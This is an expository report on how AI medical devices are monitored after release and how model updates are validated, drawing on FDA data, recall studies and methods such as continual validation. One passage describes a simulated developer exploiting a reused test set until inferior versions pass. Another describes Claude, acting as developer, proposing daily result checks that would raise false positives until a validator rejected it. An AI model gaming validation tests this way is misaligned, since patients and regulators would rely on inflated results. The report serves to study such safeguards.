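Investigators can learn a good deal from a correction report, because the maker has to describe the events behind the correction, the action it took, any injuries and the number of devices affected. The report identifies the device by its unique identifier or by model and serial number, and has no separate entry for the software version. Filing the report is not an admission that the device caused harm. If the maker decides that it doesn't have to report, it must record its reasons, and the FDA can inspect them.

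### What MAUDE holds on AI devices

The FDA had authorised 950 AI devices by August 2024. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studied 823 of them, cleared between 2010 and 2023, and found 943 incident reports. Two products accounted for 594 of these reports: a machine that identifies microbes (319) and a blood glucose meter with a phone app (275).

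The paper states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, against about 85% for devices without AI. That is hard to reconcile with its own table, in which the four most-reported device types cover 776 reports, or 82%. Reports are highly concentrated on either figure, but this doesn't show that these products are worse than others. Nobody knows how often each device was used, and the makers of these products may be more careful about reporting.

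None of the 943 reports included the location of the event. The date was missing from 32%, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. Some makers tried to find out more but failed. In one case, a glucose meter user refused to go through the problem with the company.

Entries that look complete can also mislead. Two deaths in MAUDE are attributed to these devices, both to the glucose meter, but in one case the caller later said the death was unrelated, and in the other nothing indicated that the meter was involved. Another report, filed as an injury, concerned a heart analysis that wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The maker traced the mistake to an analyst, not the software.

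In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) assessed whether AI had anything to do with the events described in 429 reports. They judged that it possibly did in 108 (25.2%) and could not tell in 148 (34.5%). For about a third of the reports, then, an investigator cannot establish whether the model was involved, let alone which version.

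The TruDi Navigation System, which guides surgeons during sinus operations, shows how tempting it is to blame an update for incidents without proof that it caused them. Its maker added a machine-learning algorithm in 2021, about three years after the device went on sale. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Reuters special report from February 2026, counts seven unconfirmed malfunctions and one injury before that change. Gadget Review's *AI Enters the Operating Room* puts the number afterwards at more than 100 and says that the upgrade "triggered" the increase.

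A rise that large deserves an investigation, but the rise alone cannot establish the cause. The later period was longer, and surgeons may have been using the device more often or reporting problems more readily. An investigator would need to know how many operations took place before and after the change, and then run a replay test on those that went wrong.

### Faults that no single patient reveals

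Some faults cannot show up in a report about one patient. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 are ill, something is clearly wrong. But the reporting system takes events one at a time, and none of the 100 results is a malfunction on its own.

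The same problem affects the hypothetical intensive care monitor, whose missed emergencies rise from about 100 to about 110 in every 1,000. Each miss looks like those the device has always had. If staff reported one miss in ten, the FDA would receive about 11 reports for every 1,000 emergencies instead of ten. Detecting this drop in sensitivity from 90% to 89% by the usual statistical standards would take about 15,000 emergencies under each version, and someone would have to establish the true outcome of every one.

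The FDA's recall guidance treats a rising failure rate as a possible sign that a device no longer performs as stated, and under the reporting rules a maker can become aware of a problem through a trend analysis. A hospital sees only its own cases, so this analysis falls mainly to the maker.

Babic and colleagues therefore want makers to report on the device as well as on individual patients. Every three months, a maker would disclose any significant update to the training data and any substantial change in where or on whom the device is used. It would also check whether similar patients get similar results. These quarterly reports are their most useful proposal for attribution because they would give investigators a dated list of changes to compare with incidents, similar to the one Japan's scheme gives the regulator.

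They also suggest food-style labels stating which patients a device was tested on, and an independent investigation of deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. Investigating first would make the reports more accurate but also delay them, and a hospital has only 10 working days to file.

### What recalls add

Makers usually recall devices voluntarily, and the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* says the agency rarely orders a recall. Recall records therefore mostly show faults that makers chose to act on. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked all 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%), and 43.4% of the events came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all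 510(k) devices. They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so one fault can appear several times. A health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the numbers.

Lee and colleagues attributed 109 events to diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 to lost or delayed functions, 27 to physical or biochemical hazards and two to postmarket changes. Updates may have caused more than those two events, because the makers themselves supplied the causes and a bad update could easily appear among the diagnostic errors. The study also excluded software updates that nobody had labelled as recalls, so it would miss an update that was quietly rolled back.

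Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) later found a slightly lower recall rate in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Of the 903 devices they followed up to August 2024, makers had recalled 43 (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. They also searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found no matching report or notice, so someone watching MAUDE would have seen no early signs of trouble. Either the makers discovered those faults by other means or the search, which relied on product and company names, missed the reports.

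Makers had recalled nine of the 18 devices with reports that Ren and colleagues coded as having insufficient information. After adjustment for other factors, the recall rate for these devices was about three times that of devices without such reports, but the association is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 12.9.

### How often cleared devices change

If makers rarely update their models, few incidents can come from updates. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) looked for updates in the FDA filings of 416 AI devices up to July 2023. The filings showed updates of any kind for 101 devices, typically 17 months after the previous authorisation. Makers reported retraining the model on new data for only six of the 416 (1.4%). Another 22 devices had model changes that the filings did not explain. Even if all 22 involved retraining, the share of devices with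 retrained models would be under 7%.

Those figures cover the period before change control plans became established, and nobody appears to have repeated the count since. A new count based on the same kind of filing would miss retraining done under a plan, because such retraining needs no filing. For example, the maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, retrained it under an authorised plan, using the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original device (*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, 2026).

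*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found such plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the researchers could find a list of planned changes for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, arrangements for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. Of the plans with notification arrangements, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 33% put a notice in the software itself. A doctor who doesn't reread the instructions might not know that the model had changed, and so would not mention the change in an incident report.

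Use of the plans is growing in radiology, which has most of the AI devices. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data up to April 2026, identified 34 radiology AI devices with a plan, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Retraining was among the most common planned changes. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or specified how far performance would have to fall to trigger retraining. For nine of the devices, the FDA's database conflicted with the device's summary, and the researchers had to resolve the discrepancy manually.

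### Whether few reports mean few problems

There may be few reports partly because there are few problems. Most of these devices seem to have run for years on the model the FDA first cleared, and many do work in which an error is unlikely to hurt anyone. Paragon Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) argues that some AI devices are predictable and that some unpredictable ones pose little risk. It proposes extra monitoring only for devices whose unpredictable output could cause real harm, with the ordinary safety rules covering the rest. Ren and colleagues' results partly fit this view. Makers had recalled 2.1% of software-only devices, compared with 12.1% of those that combined software with hardware, so some recalls of "AI devices" may have had little to do with AI.

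This is a good reason not to monitor every device equally closely, but a weaker reason to be reassured by a short list of reports. MAUDE had only two reports for a remote patient-monitoring system, but in both the system had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people. Doctors who find a tool unhelpful may also stop using it without telling anyone, and the rules do not require them to report it.

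The part of the argument that depends on models changing rarely will also weaken as more makers retrain their models under change control plans. An undated report will be harder to match to a version when there are several.

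## Testing whether an updated medical model is still safe

A maker that retrains a model under a change control plan tests each new version against pass marks the FDA agreed to in advance. A test good enough for one update can be too weak for a long series of updates.

### How small risks and small losses add up

Suppose a test gives a harmful update a 5% chance of passing, a common standard in statistics. If a maker proposes 20 harmful updates over the years and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, calculate that this chance exceeds one half after 14 harmful updates, or after 139 if each has only a 0.5% chance of passing. On a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, 14 updates take less than three days.

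These figures describe a bad case. Only harmful updates can pass wrongly, so if five of the 20 are harmful, the chance that at least one of them passes is about 23%. A harmful update that falls far short of the pass mark has much less than a 5% chance of passing. But the maker doesn't know in advance how many of its updates will be harmful.

The second problem is slow decline, which the FDA's comparison with the original version is meant to prevent. If each update may lose one percentage point of sensitivity against its predecessor, ten updates can take the intensive care monitor from 90% to 80% without any update failing the test. Even a perfectly accurate test would not stop this, because the rule permits each loss. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from trials that compare each new drug with the last one approved.

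Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a manufacturer whose model slowly gets worse as it is updated. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the current one on either sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy patients that a model correctly clears) and 1.25 points better on the other, with the measure that worsened alternating between versions. The approval rule allowed a loss of up to five points on one measure if the other improved. When it compared each version only with the latest approved one, it approved about nine updates, and sensitivity fell from the original model's 78.8% to 71.5%. When it compared each version with the original, sensitivity ended at 77.9%.

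Comparing updates only with the original model can also let performance decline. In another simulation, the versions improved at first and then alternately worsened and recovered. The rule that compared updates only with the original kept approving versions worse than the one in use, and ended with a sensitivity of 74.9%. The rule that compared them with the latest version ended at 80.1%. These results support the FDA's recommendation to make both comparisons.

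Feng and colleagues also tried a stricter policy, which compares each candidate with every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. It avoided the decline in both simulations but was slower to accept good updates. When every proposed version was a real improvement of four points, average sensitivity over the period was 75.3% under the strict policy and 77.1% under the rule that compared candidates only with the latest version.

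### How a test set wears out

Every test needs data from patients whose true condition is known. Such data are expensive, so a developer will want to reuse the same test set. The first test is fair because nobody has used those patients to shape the model. After that, the developer keeps the changes that passed and drops the ones that failed, so later versions begin to fit the peculiarities of those patients.

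In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, a team that included four FDA scientists, simulated a developer who reuses the same test data. The developer starts with the best possible model, so any change makes it worse. The developer tries 50 changes on the same 100 patients, learns only whether each one passed, and makes further changes in the same direction as those that did. With an ordinary test that allowed a 10% chance of error each time, at least one inferior version passed in 75% of the simulations.

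The team measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a healthy one. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. The simulated developer was trying to exploit the test set, so an honest developer would probably do less damage.

The FDA's guidance calls for sequestered test data, as *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes. Sequestering keeps developers from training on the test patients, but it doesn't fully solve this problem, because the simulated developer needed only the pass and fail results.

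Feng and colleagues propose telling the developer only whether each update passes or fails, and sharing one error allowance among all possible tests. Each result can lead the developer to make a different next update, so a series of 15 updates has 32,767 possible tests. Dividing the allowance equally would leave almost none for each test. Their methods instead give more of it to likely sequences of results, pass it on to later tests whenever an update succeeds, and account for how similar successive versions are.

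In a simulation where retraining usually helped, the equal division approved an average of two of 15 possible updates, and the best of the new methods approved 5.5. That method requires the developer to specify in advance exactly how it expects to update the model, which should suit developers that already have a change control plan. The team also tried the methods on real intensive care records, using a model that predicts dangerous falls in blood pressure 30 minutes ahead and a reused test set of 500 admissions. The methods ranked in the same order, but the differences were smaller.

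### Learning, potential and retention

Reusing the same test patients for every update makes the test less reliable. A maker can avoid this by testing each update on new patients, but then the model and the test change together. If the score rises, the new model may be better, or the new patients may be easier to diagnose.

Retraining also involves a trade-off between plasticity, a model's ability to learn from new data, and stability, its ability to keep what it learned before. A model retrained on scans from a new machine may become worse at reading scans from the old one. This matters if hospitals still use the old machine.

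Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, propose three measurements that separate these effects. All of them work at the FDA, though the paper states that it does not represent FDA policy. The measurements are for adaptive models and work with any suitable score:

- **Learning** is the new model's score on the new test set minus the old model's score on the new test set.
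- **Potential** is the old model's score on the old test set minus its score on the new test set. It is the drop that users would have seen if the maker had left the model alone.
- **Retention** is a weighted average of the new model's scores on all the earlier test sets, with more weight on recent ones.

By these definitions, the change in the ordinary score, from the old model on old data to the new model on new data, equals learning minus potential. In one of the paper's constructed examples, two devices both go from 0.6 to 0.8. For the first device, the old model also scores 0.8 on the new data, so learning is zero and the whole gain comes from easier patients. For the second, the old model still scores 0.6 on the new data, so the whole gain comes from the update.

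Burgon and colleagues then trained image classifiers on X-rays from two public collections. They defined each population by its collection and type of X-ray equipment, and varied the mix of populations across an initial model and four updates. Each step used 1,050 patients for training and 300 for testing, and they repeated each experiment 25 times.

When one population gradually replaced another, performance and retention stayed fairly stable. Potential was highest when the new population first appeared, and learning followed it closely. The team then repeated the experiment with all but the model's last layer frozen, which limited what it could learn, and performance declined step by step. Retention held steady but learning never reached potential, so the model was failing to adapt to the new patients rather than forgetting the old ones.

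In a third experiment, three populations followed one another more quickly, and the model scored highest at the step with the lowest potential. The high score came more from an easier test set than from a better model.

The measurements describe an update, but the paper sets no pass mark for any of them, so they aren't enough to decide whether to accept it. The experiments used one type of model and one task. They also used equal numbers of sick and healthy patients throughout, so they don't show what happens when a disease becomes more or less common.

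Retention can also hide a serious loss because it is a weighted average. With the paper's weights, retention for a third update gives about 51% of the weight to the most recent earlier test set, 31% to the one before and 19% to the original. If the model's score fell from 0.85 to 0.65 on the original test set and stayed at 0.85 on the others, retention would fall only to about 0.81. A maker should therefore report the score on each earlier test set as well as the average.

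### The BRIDGE acceptance gate

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, proposes a decision rule that addresses a flaw in how developers commonly choose updates. They try many candidates on some validation data, pick the best, and accept it if it beats the current model on those same data. The best candidate's score is partly due to luck, so its apparent gain is too large on average. Sunaryono calls an accepted update a false improvement if it does no better than the current model on separate data. A tie counts as a false improvement because replacing a model has downsides even when nothing improves.

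The gate uses only data that the maker has already labelled. In the standard set-up it works as follows:

1. Train the component models on 630 cases, and divide another 1,800 into three groups of 600.
2. Choose the best of 173 candidates on two of the groups, and compare it with the current model on the third.
3. Repeat this until each group has served once as the judge, and combine the three sets of results.
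4. Resample the combined results 20,000 times, calculate the gain each time, and find the value that 95% of the gains exceed.
5. Accept an update only if that value is above 0.005. Then choose the final candidate again, using all 1,800 cases.

The last step may make the deployed version differ from the versions evaluated at the gate, so Sunaryono checked the final versions against a separate locked set of cases.

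The clinical evaluation used existing records for 12 tasks from six sources, including mammograms, intensive care admissions, Mexican COVID-19 patients and two large American health surveys. Each task had 200 trials, each with freshly drawn training data. The main measure was net benefit, weighted here so that one correctly flagged patient offsets four false alarms. Under the common rule, 20% of accepted updates were false improvements, compared with none of the 1,199 updates the gate accepted.

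This is a good result, but several details weaken it. All the false improvements that the common rule accepted came from the two surveys, and when the analysis treats the six sources as the independent units, the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The run was also a second attempt, made after an earlier one on the same tasks, with a different main measure, failed the study's own criterion. With balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, both rules accepted almost no false improvements, so the gate made no difference.

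An update that improves net benefit can also create much more work for staff. The accepted updates raised the number of flagged patients from 98 to 386 per 1,000. About 91 of the additional patients were true cases and 197 were false alarms. If four false alarms offset one true case, the net gain is equivalent to about 42 more true cases per 1,000, but a hospital might not have the staff to see about four times as many flagged patients. Part of the gain came from correcting a current model whose threshold was already unsuitable for the clinical purpose.

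The gate rejects many good updates. Of the updates that the common rule accepted and that really gained more than 0.005, the gate kept 80% in the clinical tasks and as few as 34% in the other datasets. A simpler method sets aside part of the data to test the chosen update. Like the gate, it let through no false improvements in the clinical tasks, but it accepted fewer worthwhile updates. The gate accepted about 50 per 100 decisions, and the simpler method accepted 41 or 46, depending on how much data it set aside.

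The gate also evaluates each update separately. On 11 datasets that Sunaryono had not used in development, 1.1% of accepted updates were false improvements. If that rate held and the errors were independent, a maker would have about a 50% chance of at least one false improvement among 63 accepted updates. Sunaryono does not bound the risk of error across a series of updates or address patient populations that change over time, leaving both to future work. The candidates were mostly new thresholds and new blends of existing models for tabular data, so the results provide little evidence of how well the gate would work for an image model retrained on new patients.

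### Continual validation

Sun and colleagues address the whole series of updates. Their method, continual validation, is for AI analysts, which are agents that analyse a study's data and reach a decision. It limits false positives, such as a claim that a generic drug is equivalent to the original when it isn't. It aims to keep the chance of a false positive at or below 5% for each decision, however often the analyst changes and whether a developer or the analyst itself proposes the change.

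Before each release, a validator freezes the proposed version and simulates new studies in many scenarios where the correct answer is always "not equivalent". One scenario, for example, has 36 volunteers, a 10% dropout rate, and a true difference between the drugs exactly at the regulatory limit. The validator runs the new version and a fixed reference analysis on the same simulated studies and calculates an upper bound on the new version's false-positive rate. The new version goes into use only if this bound is at most 4.52% in every scenario. The threshold is 4.52% rather than 5% to allow for the small chance that a bad version has passed.

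The method addresses the problems above in three ways. The simulated studies are new each time, so a developer can't fit a version to them. The reference analysis never changes, so small losses can't build up from one version to the next. The method also caps the chance of releasing any version above the limit at 0.5% over the system's lifetime.

The validator divides that allowance among all attempts, including failed ones. It reserves 0.1% for errors about the reference analysis. The first proposed update gets 0.24%, and each later one gets 0.24% divided by the square of its attempt number, so the second gets 0.06% and the tenth 0.0024%. These shares never add up to more than the remaining 0.4%, however many updates are proposed. The number of simulated studies needed grows only slowly as the shares shrink, and comparing updates with the reference analysis reduces it much further. In one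 setting, a first update that adds no false positives needs 1,414 simulated studies per scenario with the comparison and 28,008 without it.

In the experiments, the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. The first analyst judged whether two drugs were equivalent, and the second decided whether an online shop should launch a new feature. The table shows power, the chance of detecting a real effect, as a share of the power an ideal validator would have achieved by choosing only valid updates.

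| | Drug equivalence | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Highest false-positive rate with no validation | 9.8% | 18.3% |
| Highest rate with continual validation | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Power kept by continual validation | 82% | 96% |
| Runs in which a reused benchmark passed a version above 5% | 20% | None |

In one of the shop runs, Claude proposed checking the results every day, which would have raised the false-positive rate to 17%. After the validator rejected this plan, Claude wrote a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence. The validator rejected 30 updates for the shop. Of these, 28 were above the limit and two were slightly below it.

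The guarantee covers only the scenarios that the validator simulates. Sun and colleagues also tested the drug analyst in 690 other scenarios, and its rate exceeded 5% in 24 of them, with a maximum of 5.8%. All 24 involved volunteers dropping out for reasons connected with their results. The failure was mild, but real studies could differ from the simulations in ways that nobody thought to test.

### What each method guarantees and costs

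| | Guarantee | Assumption about future patients or studies | Cost in good updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, potential and retention | None; it explains a change in the score | The newest test set resembles current patients | None, unless the maker adds a pass mark |
| BRIDGE | No bound for a single device over its lifetime; 0% to 1.7% false improvements in the tests | They resemble the cases already labelled | Refused 20% to 66% of worthwhile updates that the common rule accepted |
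| Continual validation | At most a 0.5% chance of ever releasing a version above the limit | They follow one of the simulated scenarios | Lost 4% to 18% of the power an ideal validator would have reached |

The last column does not rank the methods, because the studies measured different costs on different tasks.

Continual validation offers by far the strongest guarantee, and Sun and colleagues suggest that it could support change control plans. It would be harder to apply to a diagnostic device than to a drug study. The method's validator can create thousands of studies with known answers, but the maker of the intensive care monitor would need either simulated emergencies realistic enough to stand in for patients or a supply of new real emergencies.

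Limiting the risk of wrongly passing any update over a model's lifetime takes more data than limiting that risk in each test separately. Suppose a maker must show that each update detects more than 87% of emergencies, and an update that actually detects 90% should have a 90% chance of passing. By a standard approximation, a single test with a 5% risk of wrongly passing an update needs about 1,000 emergencies, so ten separate tests need about 10,000. If the maker instead keeps the risk at 5% for the whole series, and divides it as Sun and colleagues do, the tenth test needs about 2,600 and all ten need about 21,000, roughly double. A maker that commits in its plan to a fixed number of updates could divide the risk equally and need somewhat less data.

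None of the three methods can guarantee much if patients change in unexpected ways. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods for controlling errors over a series of updates are valid only if the data keep the same distribution. In the 2019 simulations by Feng and colleagues, the strict policy failed when the ranking of the versions kept changing. It approved versions that looked better for a while but were worse on average. Mean sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for a model that was never updated. The authors suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approval only in between.

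### What a passed test shows after an incident

When a patient is harmed after an update, the maker will probably point out that the update passed its test. If the maker ran the test properly, passing is good evidence that the new version performed acceptably on average, for patients like those in the test set, at the time of the test. The result is also relevant to what the maker knew when it released the update.

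A pass is weaker evidence that an update is safe when more of the maker's proposed updates are harmful. Suppose harmful updates pass 5% of the time and good ones 90%. If one in ten proposed updates is harmful, only about 0.6% of those that pass are harmful. If nine in ten are harmful, about 33% of those that pass the same test are harmful. An investigator should therefore ask for the record of failed attempts and find out how often the maker had used the test set before.

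An average can also hide a failure in a small group. Suppose the monitor's test set contains 2,000 emergencies, 40 of them in patients with pacemakers. If an update cuts sensitivity in those patients from 90% to 50%, the monitor misses 16 more emergencies, and its overall sensitivity falls by 0.8 points. The update can easily pass a test with a margin of three points. If the patient who died had a pacemaker, the overall result is almost useless for judging whether the update was to blame.

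The patients may also have changed since the test. Suppose the old version detected 90% of emergencies last year and the updated one detects 86% this year. An investigator who compared only these two figures would blame the update. But suppose the old version detects only 82% when run on this year's recorded signals. Potential is then eight points, the old version's decline between the two years, and learning is four points, the updated version's advantage over the old one on this year's signals. The update recovered half of the decline, and rolling it back would lower sensitivity from 86% to 82%. A replay test is still needed to determine whether the update caused a particular patient's missed alarm.

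## Medical devices built on another company's model

Under a change control plan, the maker of a device tests each update before patients use it. When the device runs on a model that another company supplies and updates, patients may use an update before the maker has tested it. For example, a company might sell a symptom assistant that asks patients about their complaint and advises them whether to seek care. If the assistant calls a rented language model by an alias, the supplier can point the alias at a newer model overnight, and patients will then get advice from a model the maker has never tested.

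Even if a plan could cover "updates by the supplier", it would require tests before release, and in this case the supplier has already released the update.

The maker could call a snapshot instead of an alias until the supplier withdraws the snapshot, but the supplier could still change its router, filters and serving software. Or the maker could download a model with public weights and run it on its own servers. It would then decide on every change itself, but it could not use the supplier's newest models if those are available only for rent.

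### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). Many of these devices depend on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other companies build products. The paper is not guidance. The FDA states on the paper's page that it is not proposing policy or addressing whether it has the legal authority for the approaches discussed.

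Firm rules may take some time. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's 2019 paper on AI devices led to an action plan in 2021 and to the main guidance only years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy case by case and accepted the first change control plans in 2020.

The FDA suggests judging risk on two scales. The first is what the software does, which ranges from giving neutral information to steering the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the fullest account of these scales. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether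 to go to an emergency department ranks high, although both are only advice. Among software that acts alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the ranking. It would also look at whole conversations, because a chat can begin with information and end with instructions. So if the supplier's new model gives more directive advice than the old one, the symptom assistant could move up the grid even though its maker has changed neither the software nor the label.

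The grid is still vague. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't say how much testing each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to the existing device classes. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), filed on the last day of the consultation, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It worries that a small difference in how a maker describes a device could greatly change the maker's obligations, leading makers to design around the boundaries instead of the risks.

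### Whether the FDA has cleared a generative device

Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared a device from UpDoc through the 510(k) route on 23 December 2025. Innolitics describes the device as a narrow language-model function that works under a clinician's supervision, and summarises what the FDA cleared as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside". By that description, the FDA has cleared a device that contains generative AI, but has not cleared a language model to make treatment decisions by itself.

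If a device uses fixed rules to calculate its recommendation, an update to the supplier's model can't change those rules. The updated model can still record a patient's "14" as "40", and the device will then apply the rules correctly to the wrong number. An investigator would therefore want separate records of the conversation, the values the model extracted from it and the output of the rules.

### Testing again after a change

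The FDA would have makers assess a device before release somewhat as medical schools assess doctors. The maker would first run a large set of standard tests, called benchmarks, covering ten areas, including recognising emergencies, staying within the device's purpose, calculating doses and giving consistent answers when a question is reworded. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. One option is shadow deployment, in which the device processes real cases but staff don't see its outputs.

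After a modification, the maker would repeat the benchmarks and compare the scores with those from before release. Covington notes that the maker would have to evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model. This is sensible because the maker's own prompt can interact with the supplier's new weights, as in the hotel example.

Re-benchmarking a rented model can make the test less reliable. Innolitics lists contamination among the problems the FDA sees in public benchmarks, meaning that a model may have been trained on the questions, so its score overstates its ability. A private test set prevents this at first, but each run sends every question to the supplier's servers, and a supplier that trains on customers' requests could include them in its training data. The maker would need a contract that forbids such training and a reserve of unsent questions.

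Shadow deployment suits a supplier's update well if the device maker knows about the update in time. The maker can keep patients on the old snapshot, send copies of their messages to the new one and compare the replies. The Chamber asks the FDA for examples of when this kind of evidence would be reliable enough. But nobody answers the shadow model's questions, so the two conversations can't be compared directly after its first reply.

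The FDA has not decided how closely it would oversee each change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from a note in the maker's own quality records to authorisation before the change takes effect, with change control plans in between. The FDA also asks how makers should detect and evaluate changes to third-party models. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers.

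### Foundation model master files

A device maker usually knows little about how its supplier trained the model, and the supplier may not want to tell every customer. The FDA already lets a company give it confidential information about a component in a master file, which other companies can refer to in their applications. The agency now asks whether foundation model companies should be able to submit these files voluntarily.

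According to Innolitics, such a file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different patient groups, its safeguards and whether audit logs are available. It could also contain "update notification commitments", which matter most for models that change after release. For example, a supplier might promise to announce each new version a month ahead and keep the old one available for a year.

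Filing would not count as approval of the model. The device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

The arrangement has two gaps for investigators. A device maker can refer to a supplier's file without reading it, so the details might reach the FDA but not the company whose device hurt someone. A commitment to announce new "models" also might not cover other parts of the supplier's service. Anthropic warns that routing, classifiers and sampling can change while the model snapshot stays fixed, so a useful commitment would probably have to name those parts too.

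It is also unclear why a supplier would take part. The FDA refers to a "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. Innolitics thinks suppliers could compete by offering the files, since customers would find it easier to get devices cleared. That seems plausible for a supplier that wants medical customers, but much less so for one that earns little from them. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate fixed versions and notice of changes in their contracts without waiting for the FDA.

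### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

In the paper, the FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more closely after release. The maker could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift, a gradual change in inputs or performance. MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers would be responsible for the monitoring, although clinicians, hospitals and insurers might also take part.

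Innolitics argues strongly for trading studies before release for monitoring afterwards. It says that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. Monitoring, it argues, can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics helps companies get such devices to market and would gain from a lighter route, but its point about versions is sound when the model belongs to another company. For example, a six-month study that called OpenAI's chat-latest alias from the start of June 2026 would have tested five different models.

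The objection to monitoring is that it finds a fault only after it has affected patients. Suppose an update makes the symptom assistant wrongly reassure one patient in 1,000, that 10,000 patients use it each week, and that clinicians review 100 random conversations a week. They have about a 10% chance each week of seeing at least one bad conversation. Over ten weeks that chance rises to 63%, but by then about 100 patients have received the wrong advice. Reviewers can do better by reading every conversation that mentions a symptom such as chest pain, but this helps only with dangers that someone has anticipated.

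Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA would relax its requirements before release in exchange for more monitoring afterward. The agency has already said in guidance on other devices that data collected after release can sometimes make up for uncertainty before it, but in her experience it has been reluctant to act on this. She also notes that the quality rules require a maker to verify a device again when its design changes, whereas a generative device may drift without any distinct change. The rules may need updating, and monitoring devices after release may require new legal powers. If the FDA relaxed its requirements without those powers, it might be unable to enforce the monitoring.

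RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments on the paper, which give widely differing advice. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be accountable for the safety and performance of these devices because, they argue, those who make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is persuasive when one company builds everything. But a device maker that uses another company's model can test the finished product without being able to inspect the model, and the supplier, which knows the model, may never have seen the product.

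MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed, the manufacturers' trade group, opposed universal monitoring requirements in an earlier consultation on measuring how AI devices perform in practice. AdvaMed warned that "duplicative or prescriptive" rules could harm both safety and innovation, and preferred to rely on the existing quality rules. Manufacturers who share this view may welcome the lighter evidence requirements before release but resist the monitoring meant to make up for them.

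The exchange looks most reasonable for devices low on the FDA's grid, where a fault is likely to be noticed and do little damage. It is much harder to defend for rare and severe errors, which a sample of conversations will mostly miss. It also makes little sense unless the maker can act on what it finds. A maker can't roll back if its supplier has withdrawn the old model, so it should have a fallback ready, such as a second supplier's model that it has already tested or a simple form that sends every urgent case to a nurse.

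### AI judges

A generative device can produce thousands of answers a day, and having clinicians review them is expensive. The FDA therefore asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. In its benchmarking principles, the FDA wants graders to be independent of both the device maker and the model company, and says this "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM" (a large language model).

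Innolitics has proposed AI judges since 2024. A device maker would have experts grade 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, then use those grades to train a model that grades the rest. Engineers and radiologists would then audit this judge, which would need an acceptance rate above 95%. Another company's model could also check it.

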